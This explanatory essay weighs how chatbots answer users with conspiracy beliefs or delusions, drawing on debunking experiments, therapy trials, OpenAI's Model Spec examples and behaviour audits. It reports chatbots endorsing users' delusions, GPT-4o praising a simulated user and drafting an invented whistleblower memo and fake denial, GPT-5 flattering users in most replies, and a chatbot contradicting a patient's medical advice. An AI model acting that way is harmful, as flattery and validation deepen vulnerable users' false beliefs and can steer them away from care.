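The closest thing to a test of gentle non-engagement is the control conversation, which is about an unrelated topic such as pets. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, a single message of tailored facts lowered belief by about 10 points more than that conversation did. A reply that acknowledged the belief might do better than the control, because people who feel understood may become less defensive. It might also do worse, because a user could take the lack of any objection as agreement. Any benefit seems unlikely to close the gap, since friendliness had almost no association with belief change in the same research.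 Researchers could settle the question by adding one more group to their next experiment.

The argument also depends on the model being right. When researchers told models to promote conspiracy theories to undecided people, arguments for the theories worked about as well as arguments against them. A developer therefore has good reason to let a model dispute the claim that NASA faked the moon landing, where the facts are well established, but less reason to let it argue confidently about a shooting that happened yesterday.

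### How delusions differ from conspiracy beliefs

The table compares a typical conspiracy belief about public events with a typical delusion about oneself. Individual cases can differ from both descriptions.

| | Conspiracy belief about public events | Delusion about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Example | NASA faked the moon landing | Newscasters read my thoughts |
| Subject | An event that anyone can investigate | The person's own experiences and importance |
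| Social support | Many strangers share it, and sometimes friends and family do | Usually nobody else shares it |
| Distress | Often little | Often severe, especially if the person feels threatened |
| Response to evidence | An average fall of 12 to 17 points after one conversation in 2024 | Resistant by definition, with small average gains from therapy |
| Randomized tests of AI dialogue | Several | Apparently none |

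The difference in subject limits what a model can offer. It has a great deal of information about the Apollo programme, so it can explain why the flag moved, but it has no record of what a user was thinking when a newscaster seemed to reply. General facts about television, such as newscasters' use of scripts, don't explain why a particular sentence felt like an answer to a particular thought.

A chatbot has less to add if a person with a delusion has already heard the obvious objections. People with delusions have often heard relatives and doctors say that the belief is false, and they still hold it. Many conspiracy believers, by contrast, may never have heard a good answer to their own reasons until the debunking model gave them one. A delusion might still be easier to weaken in one respect, because the person has no allies who share it. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the conversation did seem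 to work a little less well on people whose friends and family shared their theory, though the difference could be chance.

High belief ratings don't make up for the lack of patients in the study. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell even among the fifth of participants who were most confident at the start. But someone can be completely certain that NASA faked the Moon landing and still sleep well, go to work and enjoy arguing about it. A belief rating measures only confidence, whereas clinicians making a diagnosis also consider how a belief fits with the rest of a person's experience and behaviour. Even if a few people with delusions took part, the averages don't show how they responded.

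The study's participants are therefore a good match for most people who mention a conspiracy theory to a chatbot, but a poor match for people with delusions. This doesn't prove that presenting facts can't reduce delusions, and evidence from therapy suggests the answer is less simple.

### What therapists do about a disputed belief

*Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how language models respond to simulated users with delusions, summarises the clinical guidance. Clinicians should acknowledge the person's distress, explore how the belief affects their feelings and behaviour, and direct them towards appropriate care. They should avoid both blunt confrontation and collusion (going along with the delusion).

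According to *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary on delusions and the media, psychological treatment balances support with "gentle confrontation", so a therapist who never questioned a delusion would leave out part of the treatment.

The main psychological treatment for delusions is cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. Therapist and patient usually meet many times over several months. They work out how the patient came to hold the belief, consider other explanations, and may test a prediction together. For example, a patient who expects to be attacked on the way to the shop might walk there with the therapist. This is closer to guided questioning than to the debunking conversations, because much of the evidence comes from the patient's own life. The therapist also has time to earn the patient's trust before questioning anything.

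Meta-analyses have consistently found that this therapy slightly reduces the group of symptoms that includes delusions and hallucinations. Up to early 2021, it had not produced better results at the end of treatment than befriending, in which a therapist spends a similar amount of time in friendly conversation without working on the delusion. Researchers have since developed treatments that aim for larger effects on persecutory delusions, in which people believe that others intend to harm them. Some of these treatments focus on helping patients feel safe.

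Befriending is the closest thing in the clinical research to gentle non-engagement. If months of skilled work on a delusion do no better than friendly company, a person may not lose much when a chatbot leaves the delusion alone. But failing to find a difference between two treatments doesn't show that they are equally good, and hours with an attentive human differ from a sympathetic paragraph from a model. The comparison weakens the assumption that facts must help, but it doesn't show that non-engagement is best.

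The treatment SlowMo is relevant because it uses software and deals directly with reasoning, by trying to interrupt fast, unexamined thinking. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial with 361 people who had clinical paranoia. SlowMo had no effect on the trial's main measure of paranoia at 24 weeks, but it improved other measures of paranoia. The researchers, quoted in Healio's *blended digital therapy improves paranoia in psychosis* (2021), considered those gains at least as large as those from standard therapy, in fewer sessions.

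Patients' well-being, quality of life and view of themselves also improved, though these secondary results are weaker evidence because a trial with many measures tends to produce some favourable results by chance. The trial therefore does not support the fear that any work on a delusional person's reasoning will harm them. The researchers thought that SlowMo helped partly by getting people to slow down and worry less, which is different from supplying a missing fact.

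### The missing trial

To find out whether facts help people with delusions, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to different kinds of reply from a language model, follow them for weeks or months, and have a way to protect anyone who got worse. Nobody appears to have published such a trial by autumn 2026. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on chatbots and psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested models on simulated users whose thoughts became increasingly delusional. The models tended to reinforce delusions more when the user only hinted at them.

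*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some evidence about agreement from the chat logs of people who expressed delusions to chatbots. Many of these people believed that the chatbot was conscious. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their roughly 210,000 messages, and the people did so in 15.3 per cent of their roughly 181,000. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot.

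These percentages describe conversations that contained delusions, so they don't measure how often chatbots endorse delusions in general. With nearly 400,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. A pattern over time doesn't prove causation, because a person who was getting worse for other reasons might both believe more and draw more agreement from the chatbot.

Doctors have also begun to publish individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot appeared to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. We can't tell from one case how he would have fared without the chatbot, but contradicting a patient's doctors is clearly dangerous.

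Together, the logs, cases and clinical guidance make a reasonable case against agreeing with a delusion. They don't help much in choosing between leaving the delusion alone and contesting it, because the documented harms involve agreement.

### What OpenAI's rules withhold

OpenAI's rules mostly allow the model to give users counterevidence. They call for factual answers on most conspiracy theories, and even the rule on delusions leaves room for evidence. The model almost completely avoids discussing the belief in only one example, where a distressed user asks why newscasters are targeting them.

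On 27 October 2025, the day it published that example, OpenAI also published a different kind of reply in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The recommended reply starts with sympathy, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It explains that anxious people can feel targeted when they aren't, and acknowledges that what the user saw in the sky may still seem strange. It then offers calming exercises and suggests people who could help.

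This is a mild factual challenge. The model contradicts the belief and gives another explanation for the experience, but no detailed evidence. OpenAI therefore does not recommend gentle non-engagement for every distressed person with a delusion, and its two examples from the same day are hard to turn into a single rule. The examples may differ because the aircraft user is already panicking and asks how to make it stop, whereas the newscaster user asks why it is happening. OpenAI doesn't give this explanation.

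Clinicians might not agree on which reply is better. More than 170 of them helped OpenAI with this work, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating replies from its models. When they judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Clinicians who approved half the replies at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. The actual agreement is clearly better than that, but competent people still differed on many replies. OpenAI's scores, such as 92 per cent compliance for the updated GPT-5 on a deliberately difficult test, depend on the company's view of what a good reply is.

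### How models behave in long conversations

The replies users read may not follow the written rules. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) audited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another company's model, Kimi K2, playing the user. The conversations began from 14 opening messages, which included conspiracy theories about vaccines and weather control, signs of psychosis or mania, and homemade scientific theories.

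In half the conversations with each model, research assistants copied messages by hand into the ChatGPT website, where most people use the models. In the other half, a program sent the messages through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two research assistants then checked every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each behaviour they found from 1 to 3.

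On the website, GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was about three times as high as GPT-5's. GPT-5 also timed its suggestions of outside help better, making them more often as the conversation went on, while GPT-4o made them most often around the fourth turn and then less and less. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply, more often than it pushed back.

The models often did worse than gentle non-engagement. In one conversation, the simulated user suspected a cover-up involving vaccine vials. GPT-4o praised the user's "structured scrutiny", drafted a fictional whistleblower memo and offered to add a fake official denial. It presented the memo as a thought experiment, but a suspicious user would have come away with more and more invented evidence. Acknowledging the user and leaving the belief alone would have been better, and a factual answer would probably have been better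 still.

The audit tested each combination of model and interface in only 14 conversations, and the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. A simulated user can't become calmer or more delusional, so the audit measures only the replies, not their effects. The rubric also counts pushing back as good in itself, although clinicians would want to know how the model pushed back.

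The results may also have become outdated quickly. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025 and the reverse in early October, under the same model name. OpenAI had updated the model on 3 October to respond better to distress, which may explain the change. The API tests predate the rule on delusions that OpenAI added later that month, so they can't show whether it worked. In February 2026, OpenAI removed both models from ChatGPT.

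Other researchers have found similar problems. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to messages with signs of psychosis. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which matters because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so to use the free version. In 4,200 simulated conversations with six models, *Lost in Delusion* found a sharp divide between proprietary models and models that anyone can download, so results for ChatGPT may not apply to other chatbots.

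If users get too little counterevidence, the models' tendency to agree with them may be a bigger cause than the text of the Model Spec. Changing the Model Spec to require more facts would do little for a user whose chatbot already doesn't follow it.

### What a factual challenge can cost

Only 38 of the 1,328 paid participants in the first experiment in *Just the Facts* left before the final rating, and dropout did not differ significantly between versions of the conversation. But an ordinary user who dislikes a reply can close the window or find a chatbot that agrees with them.

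A factual message can lower average belief more than a gentle reply even if many users leave without reading it. Suppose that the factual message lowers belief by 10 points in people who read it and changes nothing in people who leave first, while the gentle reply lowers everyone's belief by 1 point. If 60 per cent of users left without reading the facts, the factual message would still lower belief by 4 points on average. The gentle reply would do as well only if those who left became about 5 points more convinced. Most users would also have read the first factual message before deciding to leave, and a single message achieved most of the effect of a conversation.

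The risk is different with a delusion, because a person who feels dismissed may stop talking just when the model could have encouraged them to see a doctor. They could then miss a chance of treatment, which an average belief rating would not capture. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it is still a good reason for caution with people who seem ill.

Challenging a belief might also cause distress. The main results of the debunking experiments are belief ratings, which don't show whether anyone felt worse afterwards. For most conspiracy believers the risk is probably small, since a factual correction, such as why a flag moved, is not very upsetting. Losing a belief could be harder for someone whose friendships have been built around it for years. A person with a delusion may take a contradiction as another refusal to listen, or as proof that the chatbot is part of the plot. The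 SlowMo trial suggests that careful work on reasoning can go along with better well-being, but its patients received a treatment designed for them alongside usual care.

Models also make mistakes, as Gemini did about the killing of Charlie Kirk, and a mistake is more convincing when it is presented as a confident correction. Kirgis and colleagues describe a different failure, in which GPT-5 responded approvingly and without question to a simulated user who claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while apparently still typing. A model can't see where a user is or what is happening around them, which matters much more for a claim about the user's own life than for one about the moon landing.

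Finally, some people think that a company's model should not set out to change minds at all, even if it is kind and correct. In early October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. A company that could raise or lower a belief by a few points among that many people would have more influence over opinion than any newspaper. OpenAI would also be deciding which beliefs to change. For its revision of the Model Spec in early 2025, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but it acknowledged that the studies did not reflect broad public opinion.

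The best reply is that a model doesn't need to try to persuade people. GPT-4 lowered conspiracy beliefs about as much when Costello and colleagues told it only to inform people as when they told it to persuade them. So a developer could forbid persuasion and lose little or none of the effect, as long as the model still gave accurate, relevant facts. This fits OpenAI's distinction between informing users and steering them.

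This reply won't satisfy every critic who worries about the company's influence. If informing people changes their minds as much as persuading them does, such a critic has just as much reason to worry about it, and choosing which facts to mention is a form of power. The worry is strongest for political and moral questions on which informed people disagree. It is much weaker for whether astronauts walked on the moon, because the user can check the evidence elsewhere and the company gains nothing obvious from the answer.

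Silence has drawbacks too, though they don't make it wrong in every case. Most people who believe a conspiracy theory will go on believing it if they hear no counterevidence, and they may act on it if it concerns vaccines or an election. A user who raises a theory and gets only sympathy may also assume that the model has no good answer.

For ordinary conspiracy beliefs, the likely benefit of a polite factual answer seems to outweigh these drawbacks. The benefit and the most serious drawbacks are both unknown for delusions.

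### A user sure that NASA faked the moon landing

Here the evidence supports a factual reply. The user resembles many participants in the experiments, the facts are well established, and the model can give them without trying to win an argument. It should say that the moon landings happened and address the user's reasons for doubting them, or ask for those reasons if the user hasn't given any. If the user mentions the flag, explaining the rod along its top edge is more useful than citing scientific consensus in general.

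A developer should expect modest results. The groups that received facts included 320 people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, and their belief fell by 8.0 points on average. Some of that fall might have happened without the facts, and a fall of that size would leave most firm believers still believing.

If the user insists after the model has given a good answer, the model can let the subject drop without losing much, because further rounds of conversation added little to a single message in the GPT-5.2 experiment. This makes OpenAI's flat-Earth example from 2024 easier to defend. Reminding a user that everyone is entitled to their beliefs does little harm after a proper factual answer, though it would be a mistake to offer the reminder instead of the answer. If the user brings a new argument, such as one about the radiation belts, a new factual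 reply is reasonable.

The evidence gives out over longer periods and among unpaid users, who may not read the message or come back.

### A user who thinks newscasters read their thoughts

The debunking experiments provide almost no guidance here. A user who believes that newscasters can read their mind may be ill, and the belief concerns an experience that the model can't examine. Such delusions are much older than chatbots. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have found personal messages in the technology of their time, whether radio, television or websites.

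Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man with a similar belief, that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks of antipsychotic medication, his symptoms had improved only a little, and he was spending most evenings alone with an AI. The report doesn't prove that the AI slowed his recovery, but it shows that more than a belief rating may be at stake. For such a patient, drinking water and keeping in touch with his doctors are more urgent than agreeing that the messages aren't real.

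If the user seems calm, clinical guidance supports something like OpenAI's recommended reply, which suggests coincidence and asks about mismatches. The reply resembles a small part of what a therapist might do, but nobody has tested it on patients, and Chip, a chatbot that asks questions, had little effect even on the general public. The reason to use this reply is that it avoids both agreement and blunt confrontation and keeps the person talking.

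If the user is distressed, comfort and a route to help should come first. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the approved reply includes the words "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out". A frightened reader could take this to mean that the newscasters are doing so for some unknown reason. A short, kind statement that newscasters can't read thoughts, like the one in OpenAI's aircraft example, would remove the ambiguity. OpenAI's August 2026 guidance on false premises might apply here too, since the user asks why something is happening when it isn't.

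The evidence does not show that this sentence helps. It might reassure one person and drive another away. The evidence supports a long, detailed rebuttal like GPT-4 Turbo's even less, since that would give the person a lot to argue with and might distract from the advice to see a doctor.

### A user who says agents follow them because they exposed a plot

A user might write that the city is hiding poison in the water supply, that they exposed this online, and that government agents now follow them home. The claim about the water is a conspiracy theory about a public matter, but the claim about the agents concerns the user's own life. It could be a persecutory delusion, a misunderstanding or the truth, since governments and companies have sometimes put their critics under surveillance.

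The debunking experiments support giving facts about the water. The model can explain how laboratories test it, what published results show and how the user could get a sample tested independently. If the user is mistaken but not ill, this might remove much of the reason for fear. But the spillover researchers found in the first GPT-4 experiment was to other theories about public events, and nobody has tested whether doubting a plot weakens someone's belief that the plotters are following them.

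The model has no such facts about the agents. It can't see the street, so a promise that nobody is following the user would be a guess. OpenAI tells its models to avoid unrealistic reassurances in conversations about mental health. Confirming the threat would be worse. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues warn in *Delusions by design?* (2026) that chatbots may validate persecutory or grandiose ideas. This story contains both, because in it the user is in danger and important enough for a government to pursue. The conversation about the vaccine vials shows how easily a model can feed such a story by helping to build the case for it.

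A sensible reply would take the fear seriously and ask what the user has seen. The model could mention ordinary explanations, such as neighbours who take the same route home, without insisting on them. It could suggest telling a trusted person and, if the user has evidence of a threat, the police or a lawyer. Illness would be more likely, and medical help more urgent, if the user had gone several nights without sleep or believed that the agents could hear their thoughts.

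This advice rests on clinical guidance and common sense. Neither the debunking experiments nor the therapy trials tested it. A friend, doctor or lawyer can look into both the danger and the possibility of illness, which a chatbot can't do. Helping the user reach one of them therefore probably matters more than winning the argument about the water.
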